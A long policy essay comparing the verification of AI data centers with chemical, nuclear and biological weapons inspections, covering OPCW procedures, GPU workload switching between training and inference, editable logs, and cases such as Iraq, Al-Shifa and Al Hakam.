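The reverse inference, that a plant without adequate protection is not meant for weapons, failed badly in Iraq. The German government argued that a plant sold by another German firm was unsuitable for chemical weapons because it lacked adequate safety equipment. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that they had about 100 accidents a year involving chemical agents, ten of them major. Saddam Hussein's government had been willing to let its workers get hurt. Excessive protection is therefore a good reason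 to look harder at a plant, but inspectors can conclude very little from missing protection.

The clues have probably weakened since then. The study already noted that stricter environmental and safety laws were pushing ordinary plants toward better air treatment and tougher materials, which made them harder to distinguish from plants capable of making weapons. These improvements raise the commercial standard against which the Verification Annex measures specialized equipment.

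### A routine industry inspection

The OPCW met its target for industry inspections in 2025. Its inspectors visited 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 plants, 10 Schedule 3 plants and 130 plants that make other organic chemicals, across 39 countries. The organization planned 210 inspections for 2026 and a return to the pre-pandemic number in 2027. But in March 2026 the director-general warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the inspections planned for 2026.

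Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors must give a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. Schedule 3 plants and makers of other organic chemicals get five days' notice, and the inspection normally lasts no more than one day. By comparison, Iran had two hours' notice or less at Fordow.

On arrival, inspectors attend a briefing. Guidance from India's NACWC, the national authority that deals with the OPCW, limits it to three hours. The briefing covers the site and its main activities, equipment, safety and quality control, and any restrictions on access. According to the NACWC, a member of the plant's staff gives the briefing, and escort officers from the authority arrive before the inspectors to help prepare it. The inspectors spend the rest of the visit checking the operator's account.

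The inspectors then tour the site, typically following the material from raw storage through the production units to the product store and the waste treatment area. They compare what they see with the declaration and the site plan, and they can question the staff. A vessel missing from the plan or a pipe to an undeclared building would need explaining, as it would at an enrichment plant.

Records connect the tour to the rest of the year. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* even includes records of declared chemicals moving into, around and out of the site in its definition of a plant, next to storage areas and laboratories. For a given chemical, the basic check is

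opening stock + purchases + production = use + sales + losses + closing stock

This check resembles the uranium balance but is less precise, because chemical reactions turn one substance into another, some ingredients end up as waste, and yields vary from batch to batch. Inspectors can make it more precise by comparing the plant's records with its equipment. Suppose a plant declares that it makes 300 tonnes of a product a year, and its only reactor makes one 2-tonne batch a day. The product takes 150 days to make, so inspectors can ask what the reactor did on the other 215. The operator may answer that it stood idle or made something else, and inspectors can check that answer against purchase orders, cleaning logs and electricity bills.

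### What samples add

An inspector who doubts the answer can ask for a sample. Plant staff usually take it while inspectors watch, and the plant can keep part of it for its own analysis. Inspectors bring a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a mixture into its components and breaks each one into fragments whose masses help identify it. They compare the results with a database of chemicals relevant to the convention. They can also send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories to confirm a finding.

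Samples can reveal past as well as present production. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, traces of agents, ingredients and by-products soak into rubber seals and concrete floors and stay there even after someone flushes the pipes. Nerve agents also contain a chemical bond that is rare in pesticides and lasts a long time in the environment. However, a few commercial pesticides and fire retardants break down into the same final product as nerve agents, so finding that product in a plant's waste would not prove a violation. Inspectors would also need to find other chemicals from the same process, or a record inconsistent with the finding. When outsiders have only one sample and no access to the plant, as in the American case against the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan, they may never settle the dispute.

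Recent inspections in Syria show that residues can reveal chemical weapons, but also that inspectors can arrive too late to examine the equipment. The OPCW reported that a sample from an undeclared location in August 2025 tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine storage containers and 75 cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They took eight samples from 14 large, empty containers, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and had reportedly gone to a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from them.

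Sampling also covers fewer chemicals than the convention bans. An operator could violate the convention with a chemical on no schedule, but routine tests mainly look for scheduled chemicals and their traces. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), written by its panel of outside scientists, found that a lack of information was hampering verification even for some scheduled chemicals, the newest entries in Schedule 1. The board asked governments to share analytical data on those agents so that laboratories could recognize them.

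### Managed access

Chemical companies worry that inspectors will learn their recipes, so the convention allows managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. Negotiators wrote the managed access rules for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to any site in another. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, but makers of other organic chemicals can also use the rules during routine visits.

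The host may remove papers from offices, cover sensitive equipment, let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they pick at random, or limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. For this last purpose, the OPCW has software with a "blinded" mode that reports matches with the database and hides everything else in the sample. During a challenge inspection, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

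Hosts are also allowed to log off their computers and switch off data displays. At a chemical plant, this makes inspection less convenient and may keep some records from inspectors, but they can still examine the vessels, stocks and residues. In a data center, it would hide the activity they had come to check.

### Multipurpose plants and small continuous reactors

In a batch plant, workers fill a vessel, run a reaction, empty and clean the vessel, then start again, perhaps with a different product the following week. Makers of specialty chemicals build plants this way because each customer wants only a few tonnes. They choose vessels that tolerate many kinds of chemistry and connect them so that staff can change the route easily. These plants therefore have a legitimate use for spare connections and unusually resistant linings, which might look suspicious at a plant with one product.

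When a plant makes several products a year, an inspector cannot tell from the vessels which one it is making. The inspector can still establish what the vessels contain that day, which ingredients are in storage, and whether the batch records agree. To switch to a prohibited product, the operator would need the right ingredients, many of which are listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a way to protect staff from lethal exposure. Both leave evidence beyond what the vessels show.

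Continuous reactors weaken the evidence from size. Ingredients flow in at one end of a narrow tube or channel, react on the way and leave at the other end, without any pause for emptying and refilling. The volume that passes through in a given period is

Q = V × T / τ

where V is the reactor's volume, T the running time and τ the time the material spends inside. If material spends ten minutes in a one-liter reactor, 144 liters go through in a day. A batch vessel emptied once a day would have to hold 144 liters to keep up. Inspectors who look for big vessels could walk past the small reactor.

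The convention's negotiators evidently anticipated this. A state may have one small laboratory for making Schedule 1 chemicals, and the Verification Annex limits each of the laboratory's reaction vessels to 100 liters. It also forbids production lines configured for continuous operation, because even a small vessel could produce large amounts if it ran continuously. Civilian industry, by contrast, welcomes continuous reactors because they can be safer and less wasteful. The Scientific Advisory Board discussed the move "from batch to flow" at its May 2024 session (OPCW, 2024).

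A plant with a smaller reactor still needs at least a tonne of ingredients to make a tonne of product. Someone has to buy, deliver and store those ingredients, and store or dispose of the waste. Inspectors would have to pay more attention to tanks, drums and invoices and less to the reactor.

It may also become harder to trace how the reactor was obtained. The board's 2023 review noted that 3D printers could already make components such as chemical reactors from materials including metal alloys and chemically resistant polymers. A state that prints a part leaves no import record for it. The board's latest report on these questions, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examines laboratories in which software plans experiments and robots carry them out. It concludes that modular equipment, remote operation and less reliance on skilled staff "could alter traditional indicators" of work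 relevant to chemical weapons. However, such laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and the report does not describe anyone using one to produce weapons. It recommends that the OPCW formally monitor the technology and learn to assess it.

### Between a cascade hall and a server hall

The equipment in a multipurpose chemical plant is more like a data center's than an enrichment plant's. Its vessels can do dozens of jobs, nearly all of them lawful, and the owner values them for that versatility. An automated laboratory that takes orders over the internet is even more like a data center, because what it makes next depends partly on a file.

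A chemical plant's materials make it much closer to an enrichment cascade hall than to a data center. Even an automated laboratory needs the right chemicals in stock, and whatever it makes may leave traces in its tubing, whereas a chip that ran a forbidden job has no residue to sample. Changing the product requires deliveries, cleaning and often new precautions, and inspectors can look for signs of each.

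How close a chemical plant comes to a nuclear plant or a data center therefore depends on how far inspectors can follow the materials. If they can take samples and trace the ingredients, they can check the operator's account against evidence that is hard to erase. If they are only allowed to walk past the vessels and read the files they are given, they rely on the operator's declaration almost as much as they would in a data center.

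## Why the same AI hardware can train, run models or do other work

A data center operator can change workloads just by loading different software and data, because training, inference and many scientific simulations use much the same arithmetic. Writers on AI governance call such hardware fungible.

Most of the work in an AI model consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies its inputs, X, by its weights, W, to produce outputs, Y:

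Y = XW

Inference is little more than this step repeated through all the layers. Training begins with the same step and measures the error, E, at the end. It then works backward through the layers with two more multiplications in each:

∂E/∂W = X<sup>T</sup>(∂E/∂Y) and ∂E/∂X = (∂E/∂Y)W<sup>T</sup>

Running a model involves multiplying the inputs to each layer by that layer's weights. Training does the same, then adds two more multiplications per layer. The first gives the direction in which to shift each weight, and the second passes the error back to the previous layer. All three multiplications take about the same amount of computation. As a rule of thumb, a model with n weights needs about 2n operations to process one token (a word or piece of a word) in inference, and about 6n in training. Someone watching the chip's circuits would see multiplications in either case.

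AI hardware is less suited to simulations. Many of them need more precise arithmetic than AI does, and some recent AI chips do that arithmetic slowly. But scientists were running simulations on GPUs well before AI companies started buying them in bulk.

### How one server changes jobs

A server with eight GPUs can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model without anyone opening the rack or moving a cable. When demand falls in the evening, the scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, assigns the server to a training job. The system stops sending it new questions, and the server finishes the answers in progress or saves them to continue later. The serving program then releases the GPUs' memory, and a training program loads its own code, a model's weights and the other numbers it needs. The training program connects to the other servers in the job over the back-end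 network and starts on its first batch of examples.

The time this takes is roughly

T = t<sub>stop</sub> + S/B + t<sub>start</sub>

where S is the amount of data to load, B is the speed at which it arrives, and the other two terms are the time to stop the old program and prepare the new one. The operator can shorten all three. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, describe a system from the Chinese company Ant Group that keeps the weights of idle models in the server's main memory. One of their examples is a 373-gigabyte model that occupies about 47 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. At 50 gigabytes a second, a plausible speed between main memory and a GPU, each GPU receives its share in about a second. A 20-gigabit network link would need two and a half minutes to deliver the whole model.

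Their system also puts the old program to sleep instead of shutting it down, so the program can resume without repeating most of its preparation. On eight GPUs, a large model took about one second to release the hardware and about four seconds to wake, compared with more than four minutes to start from scratch.

Those figures are for swapping one inference job for another. Switching to training is harder because training needs more memory. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system for reinforcement learning that keeps both an inference program and a training program on every GPU, with only one active at a time. In one of its setups, each of eight GPUs can run inference alone, but each copy of the training program needs two GPUs. The system can't always switch a GPU to training as soon as it is free. With one common type of training software, it has to wait until enough GPUs are free to hold the training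 data between them, and can then add others one at a time.

Large clusters need a scheduler that can quickly find machines for a new job, and AI developers have built such schedulers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that handles jobs ranging from a single server to about 10,000 accelerators. When an important job needs room, the scheduler interrupts the jobs that would lose the least work, and it consistently assigns machines in under a minute. The new job then still has to load its data.

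Stopping a training run partway is routine too. Hardware fails so often in large runs that the software regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft described training jobs repeatedly resuming from the last checkpoint after failures. An operator who stops a run on purpose can resume it the same way, losing only the work done since the last checkpoint.

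A switch therefore takes hours only if the operator is unprepared. Installing new software, copying a large training dataset and finding faulty links could easily take hours or days the first time, but the operator can do most of that while the GPUs are still serving customers. After that, the evidence suggests that switching a few servers takes seconds or minutes. A hall with 30,000 chips would probably take longer, since more machines have to start together and some will fail to. Even so, inspectors at Fordow gave the plant's operator up to two hours' notice, and a prepared data center operator could change a good deal of software in that time. Arriving unannounced wouldn't help much if the inspectors couldn't recognize the forbidden job by looking at the racks.

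### DeepSeek's nights and other spare capacity

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has described switching some of its machines between inference and other work every day. The Chinese technology news site 智东西 (2025) reported that the company had published an overview of the system serving its V3 and R1 models. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek uses all its nodes for inference during the day, when demand is high. At night, when demand is low, it moves some of them to research and training.

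A node here is a server with eight H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek also served its models at the same precision it used in training, with 8-bit numbers for the main multiplications. A visitor could not have told from the chips or the number format whether the servers were training a model or serving one.

DeepSeek reported using 278 nodes for serving at the peak and an average of 226.75 over the 24 hours. The difference is about 51 nodes, or 410 GPUs. If all that spare capacity had gone to a single training run, with each GPU performing 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have taken about 19 years. DeepSeek's account is excellent evidence that operators can routinely move machines between uses, but a fleet that size doesn't have enough spare hours to conceal a frontier training run. In a fleet of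 100,000 similar GPUs with the same share free, the same run would take about 157 days.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later system whose scheduler can interrupt any task on the cluster at any time, not only at night. If the interrupted task is generating answers for reinforcement learning, the software saves each unfinished answer and later resumes from the same token. The engineers did this partly for practical reasons and partly to avoid biasing the model. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so discarding unfinished answers and starting again would gradually teach the model to be brief.

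Companies have a financial reason to make these changes faster. Shi and colleagues studied a week of requests to lightly used models on 1,100 GPUs. They calculated that other jobs could borrow about 38% of the GPUs' time if each model released its GPUs after a minute without requests and could resume within seconds. If restarting took four minutes, less than 8% would be available, because borrowing more would make customers wait too long. These are idealized upper limits from replayed traffic, and the full system has not run at that scale. Under the one-minute rule, a GPU would return to its original model about 99 times a day, so what an inspector saw it doing would be nearly a matter of chance.

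The same group of services included about 3,000 more GPUs that received no customer requests. Ant Group kept the models on them for later tests and in case it needed to return to an older version. An operator could honestly declare such machines part of a serving system and still have a lot of computing power available for other work.

Inspectors also have no normal split between training and serving users to use as a benchmark. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing the year before, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research spending went to experiments and other development work, with only a minority going to the final training runs of released models. Another company, or OpenAI in another year, could have a very different balance for ordinary commercial reasons.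 Because experiments can use so much computing, inspectors would need to establish more than that a hall was training something. Hundreds of small experiments could fill the same racks as one very large run, and a rule with a computing threshold might cover only the large run.

### What a finished job leaves behind

Inspectors who miss a secret enrichment campaign can still look for the uranium particles it left behind, but a finished computing job leaves much less to find. The GPUs' memory holds a model's weights only while the power is on, and the next job writes over them. The transistors return to their earlier states. A GPU that has trained models for a year may be more worn than one that has run them for customers, but either kind of work can cause that wear through heat and hours of use.

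Storage drives keep data without power. Deleting a file often removes only the record of where it is stored, so an examiner may be able to recover the contents until new data overwrites them. An operator can prevent this by encrypting the drive and then destroying the key, which makes everything on it unreadable at once. Clearing a whole rack is harder than clearing a GPU because servers contain many separate memories, some in parts that few people think about. Inspectors might therefore find a fragment of data, but they would still need permission to search the rack and some way to tell what the fragment had been used for.

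The other traces are logs. A scheduler may record who ran which job on which machines, and storage and network equipment also keep records. DeepSeek's software saves every token of an unfinished answer during reinforcement learning so that it can recover from a crash. Such records could give inspectors more detail about a workload than any uranium particle gives about an enrichment campaign. But the operator's staff decide what to record and how long to keep it, and they can edit the records.

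A false log entry is physically no different from a true one, whereas the operator of an enrichment plant cannot change the isotope mix of a particle. Deleting the relevant records might be enough to hide a computing job, but making all the remaining records match the false account is harder, especially if an outside cloud provider or power company holds some of them.

Daley calls the monitoring of training computation "moderately transparent" for a similar reason. The data centers and their power sources are visible, and an agreement could then compel the owners to produce usage logs.

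The essay in AI Frontiers, which criticizes the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, a scarce material that anyone who wants the technology must obtain. Computing power comes closest, but the essay argues against relying on controls over it because chips are smuggled, new suppliers may emerge and software is becoming more efficient. The essay is about who can get the technology, not how to inspect a building. Smuggling matters less to inspectors once they are inside, since they can count a smuggled chip as easily as any other.

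Other critics object to the analogy for different reasons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) focuses on who has the authority to use the technology, what safety means in each field, and the idea of AI development as a new Manhattan Project. She quotes a Foreign Affairs essay by Panda and Chris LaRoche that contrasts nuclear weapons with the public release of an AI capability that people can use and improve. Someone could accept these points and still believe that inspectors can work out what a data center is doing. Panda, writing with McKeon, thinks verification is one area where the nuclear experience offers some useful guidance for AI.

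### Reinforcement learning blurs the categories

It may not be obvious whether to call a job training or inference, even with complete and honest logs. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured reinforcement learning runs in which models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights learned to complete tasks over several turns. Generating the attempts took more than 70% of the total time. The rest went to adjusting the weights and copying the new weights to the GPUs that generate the attempts. The paper classes both generating these attempts and serving customers as inference, and notes that the teams responsible for the two often work on the same software.

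Generation's share of the work depends on whether one counts time or operations. By the rule of thumb above, generating a token takes about 2n operations and training on it takes about 6n. If the software trains once on everything it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. Its share of the time is larger because models generate tokens one at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently, and many GPUs sit idle while the longest attempts finish.

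But the software often discards attempts and generates more, because comparing attempts at a task is useless for training when they all get the same score. In one run, Gao and colleagues saw the number of attempts reach 5.7 times the intended batch. If all attempts are equally long and the software trains only on the intended batch, generation takes 5.7 × 2n = 11.4n operations for every 6n of training, or about two-thirds of the total. A rule that counted only the operations used to adjust weights would miss most of the computation in that step, but counting generation as well would require distinguishing it from serving customers.

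Even a single GPU can both serve customers and help train a model, so an inspector could correctly classify it under either use. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of customer traffic on eight GPUs, which used an average of only 18.9% of their computing capacity. Their system keeps two models on each serving GPU, one for customers and one for reinforcement learning. Customers have priority, and the second model uses the spare capacity to generate its attempts at training tasks. In tests with up to 48 training GPUs and 64 serving GPUs, training was 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as in systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and the system still met its response-time targets for customers.

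The two kinds of work can also happen in different buildings, since serving clusters are sometimes in separate data centers from the training cluster, with a much slower connection between them. The serving GPUs need the new weights after each update. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights did not change from one update to the next, so their system sends only the changes, which can take less than 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link. If a site only received weights and returned attempts, its operator could truthfully declare that it only ran inference, even though it provided a large part of the computation for a training run elsewhere.

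Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists the claim that hardware is used only for inference as one that would need technical proof. If an agreement is meant to limit reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover where the outputs go. Inspectors may be unable to establish this during a visit, because the developer may not have decided yet. It can save a model's answers to customers, or have the model write thousands of practice problems, and decide months later to train another model on them.

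### Chips and sites built for one kind of work

AI hardware is becoming more specialized, which might bring back some visible evidence of a facility's purpose. Google's 2026 generation of TPUs has one version for training, the TPU 8t, and another for inference, the TPU 8i. Nvidia also sells products meant for inference, and in December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, which designs inference chips. An inspector who found a hall full of inference hardware would have a reason to believe that its owner did not build it for large training runs, though the strength of that reason would depend on what the hardware lacks to train models.

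Training and running a model differ most clearly in how much memory they need. Running a model takes about two bytes per weight in a common 16-bit format, plus some working space. A standard training method also stores the gradient (the direction in which to shift each weight), a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes to run and 1,120 gigabytes to train, before working space. Training it on GPUs with 141 gigabytes each would require at least eight, and in practice more. Training software already divides models across many chips, so having less memory per chip makes training less convenient and somewhat more expensive.

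The difference is far greater for some inference chips. Groq's first chip had no separate memory and stored everything in about 230 megabytes on the chip, which made it very fast at producing answers. Holding the same model at one byte per weight would take about 300 of these chips, and holding the 16 bytes per weight needed for training would take nearly 4,900. Nobody would choose to train a large model that way, and the chip's software wasn't made for it. This is about as close as AI hardware comes to having a visible purpose, although training on these chips would still be physically possible with enough money and engineering effort.

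Google's two TPUs are probably much more similar to each other than either is to Groq's chip. Both are programmable chips for multiplying tables of numbers, so the label "inference" describes the work that one of them does most cheaply. A developer who owned thousands of the inference version and could not get the training version would have good reason to try training on them, though the run might take longer or cost more in electricity.

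The network between the chips is another possible clue. When many servers train one model together, they must combine their gradients for each update. For the 70-billion-weight model, the gradients total 140 gigabytes, and with a common method each server sends and receives about twice that. With eight 400-gigabit links per server, the exchange takes about 0.7 seconds. With a single 20-gigabit link, it takes about 112 seconds, so a server that computed for ten seconds between exchanges would spend over 90% of its time waiting. Slow links make ordinary large-scale training very inefficient, though developers can reduce the waiting by exchanging updates less often.

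But fast links don't show that a site is for training. The largest models are too big to serve efficiently from one machine, so operators spread them over many servers that constantly exchange data. DeepSeek does this in the inference system it described in 2025. Its models consist partly of many smaller networks called experts, only a few of which process any one token. The system places the experts on different servers and sends tokens between them. Fast links in a hall declared for serving might therefore be equipment that serving needs. Developers can also train large models with slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, whose chip-to-chip links Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules.

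An inspector can learn even less from a site's location. Companies like to put serving sites near their users and training sites where land and electricity are cheap, but a remote site can still respond quickly enough to serve users. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a site 2,000 kilometers away adds only about 20 milliseconds to the round trip, while Shi and colleagues' stricter target for serving was a typical wait of less than two seconds before the first token. A site near a city can also run training if it has enough chips and power. Bianchini told the National Academies workshop that large training jobs cause much bigger power swings than inference, but those swings depend more on the job than on the site's location.

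Chip specialization also helps inspectors less with reinforcement learning than with other training. A developer could generate attempts on inference chips, in a hall near its customers with only a modest link to the outside, and adjust the weights on a smaller set of training machines elsewhere. Hardware that is bad at training, and that the owner had declared for inference, could then do much of the work of a training run.

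## The objection that nuclear and chemical inspections never relied on equipment alone

Critics of this contrast can point out that nuclear plants once seemed as opaque as data centers do now. As Vaynman and Volpe recount in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a senior American official argued in 1967 that intelligence services could often find another country's nuclear facilities, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Governments responded by building a system of declarations, measurements and records for plants whose appearance revealed little about their use. On this view, a data center's purpose is harder to determine only because nobody has built such a system for data centers yet.

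### Material accounting

The core of nuclear safeguards is bookkeeping. An operator divides a plant into areas and keeps a running account of the nuclear material in each one. About once a year, the staff measure everything that is actually there and compare the total with the books. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (B + R) − (S + E)

B is the opening inventory, R is what the area received or produced, S is what it shipped or discarded, and E is what the staff find at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. It should have 600 left. If the staff find 594, the MUF is 6 kilograms.

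Since no material balance is exact, inspectors compare the material unaccounted for (MUF) with the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's traditional goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched or natural uranium.

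Accounting alone can't meet that goal in a very large plant. A reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. If the annual balance has a standard error of 1%, the error is 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error. That is some 260 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. A monthly balance with the same percentage error would lower this to about 22 kilograms, which is still too much.

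In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered about 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than calculated. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained, which left about 59 kilograms unexplained. Nobody seriously suspected Japan of making a bomb, but it could not be ruled out from the plant's accounts alone. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and instruments that track the material between measurements.

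An accountant who had never seen a reprocessing plant could do most of this arithmetic. This is good evidence for the objection, because the world's best-developed inspection system depends far more on records and measurements than on a plant's appearance.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq shows what happens when inspectors check little beyond what a country declares. It joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and confirmed that the declared reactor fuel was still there. They checked again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and found all of the fuel in place.

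Other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not visit, housed part of a secret weapons program. Iraqi scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium without telling the agency. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, they were enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to bend beams of uranium so that the lighter atoms curve more sharply. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and then largely abandoned the method as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. Iraq was also preparing to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel between two inspections, but the bombing of January 1991 interrupted that plan.

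Inspectors could not tell Iraq's real purpose from its declared equipment, which supports the objection that the contrast is overstated. But equipment mattered a great deal once they could inspect other sites. In June 1991, they caught up with a convoy of trucks leaving a military site near Fallujah and photographed the calutron parts on board while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The purpose of those parts was clear without any records. Inspectors had failed to find the program earlier because they had no access to the right buildings. A specialist who walked into Tarmiya in 1990 would probably have recognized the machines. A specialist in a secret AI data center would recognize the accelerators too, but would still not know what they were computing.

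### Judging the state as a whole

The additional protocol that followed in 1997 gives inspectors much more to compare. A state that accepts it has to report on its uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and on factories that make items such as centrifuge rotors, and has to describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can normally visit the places it reports with 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less if they are already at the site.

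The IAEA then considers whether a country's nuclear activities make sense as a whole. If a country with one small research reactor is buying parts for thousands of centrifuges, inspectors have reason to ask why, even if all its declared uranium is accounted for.

Krawec (2026) applies this method to AI in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper she presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). She looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools and rates how hard it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon someone could build it. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

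The IAEA combines what states report, what its own inspectors find, and everything else, including news, trade data and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because analysts check these sources against one another. She discusses three tools in detail:

- The agency's database of public information collects news, social media posts and scientific papers automatically, and analysts confirm or discard each item by hand. She rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
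- A scheme for voluntary reporting, under which states share more than they have to, gets a medium rating. AI companies already publish some information about their models and could add incident reports or summaries of the computation they used.
- The itemized list of all nuclear material at a plant would become a confidential list of the chips, memory and network equipment in a data center. She rates this low, because it would require a central body with the power to demand it.

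All three could help inspectors decide which data centers to ask about. For example, inspectors could ask a company to explain why it announced a major new model but declared only small training runs. But the list of nuclear material is useful because inspectors use it to calculate a material balance, and there is no equivalent calculation for a list of hardware.

### Al-Shifa and the missing inspection

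The dispute over the Al-Shifa factory shows how hard it is to determine a plant's purpose without a proper inspection. On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed this pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. American officials said the plant was linked to chemical weapons. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected near the plant. They said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

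Some of the officials' other claims soon proved wrong. They first suggested that the factory made no commercial medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers and had a United Nations-approved contract to send veterinary medicine to Iraq. Engineers who knew the plant said it was not suited to making chemical weapons. An American chemist hired by the owner found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. This did not disprove the original result, because he had sampled different places after a fire and months of weather. The United States opposed a UN investigation and never published its full laboratory data. In 1999 it unfroze the owner's assets but did not withdraw the accusation.

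So a real factory, a chemical trace and testimony about the equipment did not settle the matter. This only partly supports the objection, because Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. No inspector had the right to compare the plant's purchases with its products, or to take samples from its vessels and drains and give the owner a share of each sample. Those checks could probably have settled most of the argument. The missiles destroyed much of the evidence that might have shown who was right.

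### Al Hakam and biological plants

Biological plants are the closest older parallel to data centers. A fermenter, a tank that keeps microbes warm, fed and stirred, can grow bacteria for vaccines, animal feed, pesticides or weapons. Operators sterilize it with steam between batches to keep stray microbes from spoiling the next one, which also destroys evidence of what it grew. Traces of DNA may survive, but inspectors can't count on finding them. They also can't account for microbes by quantity, as they do for uranium, because someone can grow a large batch from a single vial.

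Iraq produced thousands of liters of anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in 1989 and 1990 at Al Hakam, a site in the desert southwest of Baghdad. After the Gulf War, it presented the site as a civilian plant and made animal feed and a biological pesticide there. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had far broader powers than the IAEA or OPCW normally has, first inspected Al Hakam in 1991. Its inspectors found the isolation, the fences and the widely spaced buildings odd for an animal feed plant, but they could not prove what Iraq had made there.

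The breakthrough came from suppliers' records. In 1988, Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food for microbes, though its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year for diagnosis. By 1995, UNSCOM had calculated that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said it had sent the medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons agents, but it admitted to putting them in weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

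Al Hakam is probably the best case for the view that data centers are not so different. Inspectors faced ordinary equipment and a clean tank, but they still disproved the cover story through material accounting. This took about four years, with access that no AI company or major power is likely to offer. The accounting also worked because legitimate demand for growth medium was tiny, so tonnes of it stood out. A data center's nearest equivalents are chips and electricity, and AI companies have lawful uses for as much of both as they can get.

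The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate to carry out such inspections. Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would do little to catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and governments have not adopted a replacement protocol.

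This failure does not prove that nobody can verify a technology that uses general-purpose equipment, although people sometimes cite it as proof, because nobody ever carried out the protocol's inspections. Many other governments were willing to go on negotiating, and the United States had secret biodefense projects, which may have made visits less attractive to it. The episode does show that a powerful country can decide that the likely benefit of inspections is too small to justify exposing its secrets, which could easily happen with data centers.

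### Where the four technologies stand

*Dual Use Deception*, a paper in *International Organization* by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, examines this trade-off. They argue that the success of arms control depends partly on two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how similar the military and civilian versions are to develop and deploy, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors at a site full of widely used technology may learn about many things the agreement does not cover.

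When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, arms control needs intrusive inspections. If the technology is also widely integrated, those inspections are dangerous to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested their theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of them split into separate periods. They discuss AI in their conclusion but did not include it in the data.

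| Technology | Ease of telling military from civilian use | Military integration | Civilian integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Low | Low | Low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | Low | Low | High | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
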